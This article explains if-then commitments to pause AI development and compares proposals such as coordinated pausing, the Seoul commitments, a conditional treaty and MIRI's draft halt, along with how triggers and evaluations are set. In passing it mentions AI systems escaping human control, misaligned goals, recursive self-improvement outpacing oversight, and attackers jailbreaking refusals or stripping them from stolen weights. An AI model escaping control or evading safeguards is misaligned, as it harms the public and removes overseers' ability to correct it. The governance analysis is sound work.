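# If-then commitments to pause AI: agreed early, triggered by later evidence

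## What is an if-then commitment to pause, and why make one early?

An if-then commitment to pause AI is a promise to stop specified work on artificial intelligence if AI systems turn out to have a specified dangerous capability, and to resume only once specified safeguards exist. Those who sign it do so before the danger is visible. Several large AI companies have published promises of roughly this kind since 2023, and researchers have urged governments to write the same form into law. One such promise, written out in full, might run as follows:

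> If one of the company's AI models can coach a malicious person without specialist training well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, the company will offer the model only where even a determined user cannot extract the coaching, and will store the model's files where terrorists are very unlikely to get them. Until it can do both, it will neither release the model nor keep a copy. It will test its models for this capability and pause further development when the tests show that the capability is near. Outside auditors will check the tests and safeguards. The company may withdraw from this promise if a developer that does not follow it is about to build more capable models.

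The substance comes from an example in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023. His general formula is that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. The pause is a fallback, so a company whose safeguards are ready when its model reaches the capability does not have to pause.

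### The parts of the promise

The trigger is the observable condition that puts the response into effect. Karnofsky calls it a "tripwire" and tries to define it with rough figures. The malicious person in his example probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise, and a "substantial chance" might mean anything above 10 percent. Without figures like these, a company could always decide that its own model was not dangerous enough to trigger the response.

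To find out whether a model has reached the trigger, a developer runs a capability evaluation, which is a test of what the model can do. Ideally, testers would give one group of novices the model, give another group only textbooks and a search engine, and see which group built more weapons. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes, from laboratory work with harmless pathogens to written biology questions. Most of the substitutes are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably far from the trigger, but passing them doesn't show that a model has reached it. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, so that the response starts when the tests suggest the capability is near.

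The response in the example has two parts because someone could get the coaching in two ways. A user may write prompts that get past the model's refusals, or a thief may copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and then undo the training that made it refuse. Because of the risk of theft, the company promises not even to store a model that it cannot protect.

The release condition is what must be shown before work resumes. Here the condition is adequate safeguards, and one way to judge them is to have a "red team" attack them. The safeguards pass only if the attackers fail. The pause has no end date. The wording assumes that adequate safeguards will exist one day, which is plausible for weapons advice but much less so for AI systems that might escape human control. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a consensus paper that *Science* published in May 2024,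 Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) admitted that they did not know whether technical work could solve the problems of controlling such systems in time. If it cannot, a pause "until it is safe" is a ban, even if the signatories did not see it as one.

The last sentence of the example is an escape clause, which lets a party stop complying in stated circumstances. Karnofsky included it because a rule that only careful companies obey may let careless ones get ahead. In 2024 he did not think anyone would need the clause soon, because the few companies likely to build the next generation of models had all shown interest in such commitments.

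Someone must also decide whether the trigger has been met and, later, whether the safeguards are sufficient. Under the voluntary policies of 2024, the company made both decisions. Two of the policies provided for involving the board or the wider staff in key decisions, and mentioned future outside audits. Karnofsky sketched a timetable in which audits and industry standards would play a larger role within one to two years, with regulation possible soon after. Progress has been slower than that. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary and that there was no established mechanism for validating a developer's own pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable.

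### What it is not

The public is more familiar with a different proposal, an immediate pause with no "if". *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to begin an immediate, public and verifiable pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The letter named no trigger because the signatories believed that the time to pause had already come. The demand was narrower than its reputation, though. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and that existing products could stay on the market.

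In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that he would prefer an immediate worldwide pause, backed by regulation, that would stop work on more capable general models, the chips for training them and the algorithms that improve them. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, meaning systems with goals their makers did not intend, somewhere between 10 and 90 percent if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on the existing course. He still supported if-then commitments, because he did not expect a large coalition to favor an immediate pause and he worried about what a moratorium with only partial support would become. For example, a government might ban large training runs but let work on algorithms and chips continue. When the ban lapsed, developers could use all the accumulated improvements at once, and progress might be much faster than if nobody had paused. An if-then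 pause that covered only training runs would have the same defect. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

A duty to report is weaker than either pause. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, require developers to share information about risks in some cases. A developer under such a duty must disclose a dangerous capability it discovers, but may then carry on. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues urged governments to go beyond collecting test results shortly before a model's release and be ready to halt development when worrying capabilities appear. Most pauses that outsiders could enforce still require disclosure, because outsiders can't establish that a trigger has been crossed if only the company can see the evidence. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence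 explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) found that the mandatory reporting rules now in force either inadequately cover the use of AI inside AI companies or fail to specify which indicators a company must report.

### Stopping training and withholding a model

Frontier developers, the companies that train models among the most capable in the world, can pause by stopping a model's training or by finishing the model and withholding it from users. Many of these companies have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that links capabilities to safeguards, and some frameworks treat the two steps separately. In the versions that Bengio, Clare and colleagues compared, Meta would withhold a model at its "high" risk level and stop development only at "critical". OpenAI would also halt development only at its "critical" level, and required safeguards at the level below.

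Both kinds of restraint occurred in 2026, though not always because a company's own commitment required it. OpenAI briefly limited its finished GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess the model's capabilities. The public release followed on July 9, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. In its latest step, Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model by six weeks, to January, according to Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*. A delay that short is closer to pacing, which means slowing the advance of capabilities without stopping it.

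The choice between the two points matters because thieves can still steal a withheld model, and its maker can keep using it. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems that do AI research are first used inside the companies that build them, where substantial automation could occur without outsiders noticing. A promise not to release a model offers no protection against dangers that arise inside the company.

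### The case for promising early

The argument usually starts from what Bengio, Clare and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks is "slow to emerge and difficult to assess", in the 2026 wording. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The UN's scientific panel on AI described the risk of waiting more starkly in July 2026, saying that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

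An if-then commitment is meant to avoid the dilemma by having the parties agree on a response while evidence is thin and bear most of the burden only if the evidence arrives. In *Science*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones" and that relax if progress slows. Until such laws existed, they asked the major companies to set out their own if-then commitments in detail and open them to independent scrutiny. In the terms used in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), these commitments settle who acts and how without requiring anyone to predict when action will be needed.

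This resolves only part of the dilemma. People who write a trigger early can write the wrong one. Karnofsky thought of the 2024 commitments as prototypes and conceded that they might look ill-conceived within a year or two. The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations, so it does not endorse if-then commitments, and it describes the evidence that such practices work in the real world as limited.

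In 2024 Karnofsky wrote that even the best models probably lacked the ability to help novices build weapons of mass destruction. By 2025 that was no longer a safe claim. Several developers released models that year with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that ability, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues. For biological weapons, then, companies can no longer make a commitment well ahead of the evidence. They may still have time to do so for other triggers, but the biological case suggests how quickly that time can run out. Developers also won't always see a trigger coming, because new capabilities appear without anyone having programmed them and developers often discover them only after deployment, as Bengio, Hinton and colleagues noted.

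The best AI systems improve markedly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Even the experts who summarise the evidence have had trouble keeping up. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had to issue an interim update to their first report because a yearly one could not capture the pace of change. The mismatch gets worse if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Chan and colleagues conclude that, because such progress would outrun normal policymaking, governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

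Then there is the appeal to sceptics. People who think a dangerous capability imminent expect the promise to produce real safeguards soon. People who think it decades away, or impossible, expect to pay for some testing and little else. Both can sign the same text without settling their argument, and Karnofsky hoped that the resulting coalition would be broader than any that could form around an immediate pause. (Whether agreement really is easier before the evidence arrives is a question with a formal literature of its own.)

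*We're Not Ready* argues that three kinds of sceptic should all support conditional pauses: people who find the risks far-fetched, people who expect safety work to keep up, and people who think the risks are real but perhaps small, and who care more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries. This list may be too broad. The argument is good for the first group, who do not expect the trigger to be met, and decent for the second, who expect the safeguards to be ready when it is. It is poor for the third, because someone who expects the capability to arrive soon, and wants to have it before a rival state does, gives up a great deal by promising to stop there.

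The remaining argument is that an early commitment helps companies prepare, which is useful even if the pause never happens. A company that has promised to have certain safeguards by the time its models reach a certain level can use its own forecasts to plan its hiring. Anthropic said that its security and safety teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting the next level of its policy in time. Protection for model weights can take years to build, and it helps against many dangers, including ones nobody has thought of yet, so the work is useful even if the trigger proves badly chosen. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made a stronger claim, that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". They gave little support for this, though it is easy to believe for security and testing.

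### When the trigger is also the prize

The case for signing early is strongest when the trigger is a capability that a developer would rather its model didn't have, such as giving advice on building weapons. Hardly any legitimate customers want that advice, and a company that blocks it can still sell the model's other capabilities.

Some other triggers are capabilities that AI companies are trying to build. OpenAI's framework covers AI self-improvement, and Anthropic's covers autonomous AI research and development. Both address the worry that AI models will build more capable successors, which will in turn build theirs, perhaps faster than people can check the results. This is called recursive self-improvement. A model that can do AI research would also bring a "major competitive edge," which Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, give as one reason to expect companies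 to automate this work before most other work. The trigger is not remote, either. Anthropic reports that AI systems completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March.

The same authors roughly estimate how much there is to gain from automating AI research. If AI systems matched expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, one frontier developer would have enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Whether progress would then accelerate depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. When *r* is above 1, the growth of the automated workforce outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress speeds up. Historical data from three subfields of AI research yield central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range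 after full automation, and no other bottleneck emerged, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

These assumptions are very uncertain because there is little data, the models are simplified, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent the acceleration altogether. But if progress did become ten times faster, a developer that stopped for 90 days would miss about two and a half years of progress at the present rate, while a rival that carried on would not.

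Karnofsky wrote in the Carnegie Endowment paper that, in the long run, voluntary promises should not be expected to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He thought that would take regulation and probably international coordination. But governments may want the same capability for their own reasons. A company or state that signed because the trigger looked distant would have to keep its word when defection (continuing the restricted work anyway) had become far more valuable than it was at signing.

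## Which conditional pause agreements have been proposed, and whom would they bind?

A company that pauses alone loses ground to rivals that carry on, so several groups have designed promises that would bind many parties at once. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which one developer's dangerous discovery would make every participating developer stop. Sixteen companies made a looser promise at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the only one of these agreements with signatories. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) outlines a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would bind states rather than companies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.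 Their treaty has no trigger, because they think it too dangerous to wait for one.

| | Coordinated pausing | Seoul commitments | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Frontier developers | 16 companies, later 20 | States, including the US and China | States, led by the US and China |
| Trigger | A model fails tests for dangerous capabilities | Risks reach a threshold that the company chose | A large model poses "unacceptable risk" | None: limits apply from the start |
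| Who declares it crossed | Developers or outside testers, depending on the version | The company | AI safety institutes | Nobody needs to |
| What stops | The failed model and similar ones at every participating company | The company's own model | The model in question | All training above a fixed size, and some research |
| What ends the pause | The models meet a safety threshold | Safeguards bring the risk below the threshold | Not specified, presumably the institutes' approval | Broad agreement that superintelligence can be safe |
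| Penalty for breach | Bad publicity, contractual penalties or fines | None | None specified | Sanctions and, as a last resort, force |

### Stopping because a rival's model failed

Alaga and Schuett describe a conditional pause in five steps. Testers first examine each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing or releasing similar models, restricts access to similar models that customers already use, and publishes no related research. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. The first developer then seals off the failed model, investigates why it failed and builds safeguards. Work resumes when the models meet a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that started the pause.

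Alaga and Schuett's proposal is new in requiring a company to stop because of someone else's model. A developer has less reason to hide a bad test result if its rivals will lose time too, and everyone has a reason to share safety methods. But it is hard to define which models are "similar" enough to be covered. Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria but don't choose among them or set the danger threshold. A rival with billions at stake would surely argue that its own model was different. Participants must also be able to restrict access to their models, so they could not publish the weights of frontier models, because downloaded copies can't be recalled. A company whose business depends on open weights would have to change its business or stay out.

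The five steps could be enforced by anything from public pressure to law. In the weakest version, the companies promise nothing but publish their test results before releasing a model, and outsiders who find the results alarming press them to pause. Under a contract, the companies would hire a third party to test their models, notify one another of failures and pay penalties for breaking the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could make similar duties a condition of membership. Or the companies could all hire one "mutual auditor", who would test every model, tell everyone when one failed and decide when they could resume. A law could require audits and pauses and give a regulator the power to fine companies and decide when work restarts.

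Alaga and Schuett thought the mutual auditor came closest to being both useful and achievable, though they wanted legal requirements eventually. They rated the purely voluntary version below all the others. In an expert survey they cite, 93 percent of 51 respondents agreed that AI laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But agreeing with that statement did not commit respondents to anything, and in 2023 only one organization, ARC Evals (since renamed METR), seemed able to do the auditor's job.

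Then there is antitrust law. An agreement among competitors to stop making their product looks a lot like a cartel, whatever the motive. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act does much the same in the United States. American courts may not accept the defense that an anticompetitive scheme serves the public. Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, suggest several ways around the problem:

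- Companies can each commit to pausing without discussing it with the others.
- A company that reports a dangerous capability can avoid mentioning any plan to pause.
- An auditor or regulator can carry messages between companies.
- Participants can refrain from retaliating against developers that stay outside the scheme.

These precautions make a joint promise much less valuable. A company that can't talk to its rivals about pausing has little assurance that they will pause too, and companies that may not retaliate can't themselves punish a rival that stays out. The mutual auditor arrangement is affected least, because each company signs with the auditor rather than with its competitors. Governments could also grant an exemption, as they have in other industries on matters of public importance.

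Even under a lawful contract, a developer could refuse to pause and pay the penalty instead, because in many countries it is hard to force a party to do what it promised. Alaga and Schuett propose large penalties tied to revenue. These would help, but a penalty based on this year's revenue may still be small compared with what a company expects to earn from the capability that triggered the pause. They also warn that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, or a lagging one might do so to catch up.

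Chinese companies would be outside the scheme, but Alaga and Schuett thought the fear of their catching up during an American pause was "overblown". They expected pauses to be short, American export controls to limit China's supply of chips, and Chinese companies to have less incentive to build frontier models. The last reason is less convincing now. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead at around seven months, and Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. A scheme confined to American companies could therefore support only short pauses, and making a dangerous model safe might take more than half a year.

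### The promise made in Seoul

The original signatories of the Seoul commitments came from Canada, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, as well as the United States. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) requires each company to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. If no safeguards can bring the risks of a model under those limits, the companies promise "not to develop or deploy" it at all (paragraph 4).

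Taken literally, this is a strong promise. It covers development as well as release, and it lacks the escape clause that Karnofsky thought necessary for a company about to be overtaken by a rival. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it could set them high and comply in full without ever pausing. It also decides whether its model has reached them and whether its safeguards are good enough. Home governments and other "trusted actors" give input on the thresholds, and governments do so only "as appropriate". If one company stops, the others have no duty to do anything. The promise is explicitly voluntary, carries no penalty, and lets companies change their approach later if they explain the change publicly.

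The governments in Seoul committed to less than the companies did. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI helping to build biological and chemical weapons. Shared thresholds would have limited each company's freedom to choose its own, but the nations did not promise to halt anything when a model crossed one.

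The companies' first deadline was in February 2025, when they were due to publish safety frameworks containing their thresholds before a summit in Paris. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of them, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet every component of the promise. Some complied later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, four more companies eventually joined the original sixteen, and twelve companies had published policies. An undated list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Three of the six are Chinese, and none of the companies listed as having published is Chinese. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

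Stelling (2025) scored the companies' published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that a company adopting the best practice of every peer would reach 51 percent, almost three times the median of under 20 percent. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Anthropic the highest grade and failed two signatories, xAI and Mistral, as well as DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer that was not among the original sixteen. These grades cover safety in general, so they don't show that a company broke its word, but they do show that outsiders can't infer much about a company's safety from its signature.

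The Seoul text also lets companies revise their own commitments. METR lists four new versions of Anthropic's policy between February and May 2026, and a fifth after that. A commitment is weak if the company that made it can change the threshold as its model approaches it, even if every revision is sensible and public.

### A treaty with a trigger

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, companies would no longer set the threshold for a pause or judge whether AI had crossed it. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, first proposed the treaty in a 2024 TIME article, citing the call for if-then commitments by Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues. States would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Scholefield and colleagues then worked out how the treaty would operate.

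The proposed treaty would cover any model trained with more than a threshold amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The paper proposing it doesn't choose a threshold, and the earlier proposals it reviews range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test AI models, would set and revise the threshold. The institutes or other public bodies would test each model above it at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings. Developers would also undergo audits of their security and management. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the state would have to ensure that the model's development paused.

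The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and its members would need to include the United States and China. Some rival proposals would let a joint international laboratory build models too dangerous for anyone else to build, an exemption that Scholefield and colleagues reject.

The paper names the kinds of danger that count (loss of control, other malfunctions and malicious use) but does not say what level of risk is unacceptable. The TIME article suggests that developers might go ahead if they could demonstrate a risk of losing control below 0.002 percent a year, which it describes as the standard for nuclear reactors. The paper's own nuclear example is a goal of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operation, or 0.01 percent a year, which is five times as high. The difference hardly matters, because nobody can measure the risk from an AI model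 with anything like that precision. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot certify a system as "safe".

The burden of proof matters much more. The paper first requires that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the next sentence has the pause follow if they "determine" that it does. Most frontier models will probably fall between the two, with evidence too weak to show either safety or danger. On the first reading, development of these models stops and the conditional treaty becomes close to an immediate ban, while on the second, development continues and the treaty may never be triggered in time. The article's 2024 assurance that all existing AI was far below the danger level fits the second reading better, but its demand that developers show that the risk is tiny fits the first.

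The choice of judge raises a similar problem. Safety institutes know how to test models and do not belong to the companies, so they are better placed to judge than anyone in the Seoul arrangement. But the paper notes that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country, so other members would have to accept its results. China, for example, would have to trust an American institute to decide whether an American model had to stop. When the paper appeared, China had no single official institute, though five Chinese organizations did similar work between them. The paper provides no procedure for resolving disagreements between institutes.

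Some readers of the article objected that states would race to the brink and hope they could stop there. The article addresses this indirectly, arguing that once the most powerful states have signed, each will want to verify that the others comply and to prevent anyone else from building uncontrollable AI. The paper adds that oversight starts well before the brink, because testing begins at the computation threshold and continues throughout training.

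This answers only part of the objection. Regular testing makes it less likely that a state will cross the line by accident, and mutual inspection makes it harder to cross in secret. But neither slows progress toward the line, and a state that expects a pause has good reason to get as far as it can beforehand, since the pause will freeze everyone roughly where they stand. Once the pause is triggered, each state must enforce it on its own developers. Scholefield and colleagues think that trade and shared benefits could induce states to join, and the threat of losing them might also persuade members to comply, but their recommendations specify no penalty for a state that refuses to act.

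### Why MIRI would not wait

MIRI's researchers propose halting AI development well before it reaches dangerous capabilities, so that developers don't race right up to that point. Their draft agreement would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP as soon as it took effect. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither. The limit is severe, since DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted maximum to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times, and both were near the frontier in 2025. People could keep using existing models.

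A cap on training alone would still allow algorithms to improve, which is the flaw Karnofsky saw in a partial moratorium. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after four years a training run at the cap would match one 81 times larger today. Their draft therefore also restricts research that would advance AI toward superintelligence, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

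They give three reasons for not waiting. No one can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, so a plan to stop at the last moment may take effect too late. Delay also makes a halt harder to verify, because chips spread to more places and governments have more time to build secret facilities. Finally, a pause is much easier to enforce before a dangerous model exists, when inspectors need only look for large training runs. Once the model exists, they must also control every computer that could run it, and if it can do AI research, it may find algorithms efficient enough to defeat limits on hardware.

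The last reason is the most damaging to conditional schemes. In coordinated pausing, a failed test triggers the pause, so somebody already has the dangerous model by then. Testing during training and setting the trigger early reduce this problem but don't remove it. The argument from unpredictability is less decisive. If nobody knows where the danger begins, nobody can be sure it begins above 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses. They respond by guessing low, but a conditional agreement could also set its trigger low.

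The two approaches overlap. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the text that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes an if-then rule within a general halt. It would let a new international agency pause even a permitted training run if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. It goes much further on penalties than any of the conditional proposals, providing for sanctions and allowing members, as a last resort, to sabotage or destroy AI hardware, including in countries that never signed. A member that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and first remove or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

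Finke recommends only four months' notice. The fastest large data center to date took about that long to build, so a longer wait could let an outsider catch up before the members were free to respond. He mainly discusses how a limit on AI should end. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed sets out criteria for ending the treaty itself. He suggests a fixed period of restraint during which a new organization works out the conditions for resuming. MIRI's conditions are demanding but loosely defined. They include a research field with years of success in controlling AI and an established consensus that its methods work. Scher and colleagues think meeting them may take decades.

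The usual reply to MIRI is that a pause is politically possible only if it has a trigger. The TIME article argued in 2024, much as Karnofsky had, that many people would not accept an immediate halt, whereas a conditional treaty would leave existing AI alone. Scholefield and colleagues add that people may respond only to concrete harm.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI concede that the political will does not yet exist, and that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They want a text ready before that changes, and they propose reaching an agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. MIRI's *AI governance to avoid extinction* had likewise favored first building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to restrict dangerous AI, and halting later. In practice, MIRI would also prepare first and stop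 later, but governments would impose the halt when they were persuaded of the danger, without waiting for a model to fail a test.

There is little evidence that a trigger makes agreement possible. The Seoul commitments show that companies will sign a conditional promise if they can set the thresholds themselves and face no penalty for breaking it. No government has signed the conditional treaty. Well before any trigger was met, it would require states to track chips, make cloud companies report on their customers and admit inspectors to sensitive sites. MIRI's treaty needs many of the same measures. A trigger spares governments the loss of progress, which may be what they mind most, but they would still have to accept most of the intrusion at the start.

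## How is a trigger chosen, and can anyone tell when it has been crossed?

Several of the proposed treaties base their triggers on training computation, partly because it is easy to check. A developer knows the figure before training starts, and an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips. But computation is only an indirect measure of danger, and it becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. A trigger based on the dangerous capability itself avoids this problem, but someone must establish whether a model has that capability. By late 2026, this had proved harder than the people who wrote the first triggers expected.

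A usable trigger has to track a real threat, or the pause will cost a great deal and protect nobody. It must also be measurable and take effect early enough for the developer to finish its safeguards. Its wording must be precise enough that a company under commercial pressure can't reinterpret it later. Few triggers meet all these requirements. Computation triggers are easy to measure and hard to reinterpret, but they track the threat loosely. Most capability triggers track it more closely but are harder to measure and easier to reinterpret.

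### From threat to test to safeguard

The first companies to publish triggers did not explain how they had chosen them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, tried to supply the missing reasoning. He proposed five criteria for a good tripwire:

- A model with the capability would plausibly threaten society if its developer released it widely without special safeguards.
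- The possible damage is very high, meaning a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
- The safeguards are hard to build. If a cheap measure removes the danger, the company should simply adopt it, and nobody needs an if-then commitment.
- The description is specific enough for someone to design a test from it.
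- The capability might arrive fairly soon.

The damage criterion excludes more than it might seem to, because society can respond once a danger appears. An AI model very good at fraud would cause losses at first, but banks would then spend more on detecting it, perhaps with the same kind of AI.

Karnofsky kept six candidates. Two concern chemical and biological weapons (advising novices and strengthening state programs), and two concern cyberattacks (strengthening state programs and finding software vulnerabilities much faster). The other two are making mass persuasion much cheaper and automating AI research. He offered them as a starting point for argument and expected that further analysis might remove some.

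The entry on state weapons programs shows how a tripwire is derived from a threat. Many governments could pay for a secret program, but few can staff one with top experts, who are scarce and risky to recruit in secret. An AI model that could do the experts' work would remove that obstacle. More such programs would make a war or an accidental release more likely. COVID-19 cost the world economy trillions of dollars, and an engineered weapon could do more harm than a natural pandemic. The tripwire is therefore an AI model that could raise several moderately resourced state programs to the level that a well-resourced team of top experts could have reached in 2023.

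To test for this, evaluators would give the model to people with the kind of training found in a second-tier weapons program and ask them to do safe, legal tasks that normally take top-tier expertise. Karnofsky cites as a precedent the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information. As in the novice case, the safeguards are reliable refusals and secure storage of the model's weights, but here they must withstand state-backed attackers.

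Karnofsky calls a test of this kind a "limit eval", meaning the hardest evaluation that anyone could in principle run within about a year. Evaluators can use it to identify tasks that are easier to test and that a model would have to master first. A model that fails those tasks will almost certainly fail the limit eval too. If a model passes the limit eval, there is no practical way left to show that it lacks the capability, and Karnofsky thinks the developer should then arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has it.

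The tripwire's reference to 2023 prevents evaluators from reinterpreting it as a comparison with the best tools already available. Under that comparison, every new model might be only slightly more helpful than the last, and none would ever cross the line. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses a similar fixed comparison in its trigger for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The trigger applies to a model that can replace world-leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds, for a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs. The baseline is what such a team could do using only the best AI models of 2023.

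Anthropic acknowledges in the same policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. This is probably unavoidable, but it means the company will choose the tests later, when it may already know how its model performs on them. Anthropic has also changed its thresholds, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates since the previous report to the triggers for both novel weapons and AI research.

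### Why the test must fire before the danger

The buffer that Karnofsky proposed puts the trigger below the level at which the capability becomes dangerous. The gap has to be large enough to cover growth in the capability between tests and while developers build safeguards. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with ordinary safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The distance needed depends on how fast capabilities are growing.

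Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it reaches 100 on some scale, the trigger is 50, and the developer tests every three months. Anthropic's policy provides two growth rates. In its example of ordinary progress, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a year, so "effective" computation grows ninefold. If progress doubles, two years of growth happen in one, and effective computation grows 81-fold. Assuming the score rises in proportion to effective computation, which is a simplification of how real capabilities grow, the margin works out as follows.

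| | Ninefold growth a year | 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth between two tests | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| Score at the next test, if the last one was just under 50 | 87 | 150 |
| Time from 50 to 100 | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Trigger needed if safeguards take another six months | 19 | 4 |

If the model improves at the ordinary rate, the developer catches it at a score of 87, before it is dangerous. If it improves twice as fast, it can be below the trigger in one test and past the danger point by the next, even though nobody has cheated and the trigger hasn't changed. The developer could restore the original margin by testing twice as often, every six weeks. That is easy with multiple-choice questions but close to impossible with a laboratory trial that takes months.

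The last row assumes that development continues while the company builds its safeguards. The margin must then cover nine months of growth, and at the doubled rate the trigger falls to 4 percent of the dangerous level. Few people would agree to expensive precautions for a model that far below it. A developer that firmly commits to pausing as soon as the trigger is crossed can set the trigger much higher.

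Six months may also be optimistic, because no reasonable safety margin covers a safeguard that nobody knows how to build. When Anthropic (2026) announced its rewritten policy, it cited a RAND report on protecting model weights that describes its own highest security standard as "currently not possible".

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had hoped it would be clear when a model crossed a threshold. If its tests showed that a model could help produce biological weapons, for example, it would apply the safeguards and take the evidence to other companies and governments. In February 2026 it reported that this had mostly not happened. Its models had approached thresholds, but it could not tell whether they had passed them, which it called a "zone of ambiguity".

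Anthropic gave biology as an example. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, since a person may need much more than knowledge to make a weapon. Anthropic therefore supported an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people do real laboratory work. The results were still ambiguous, in part because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

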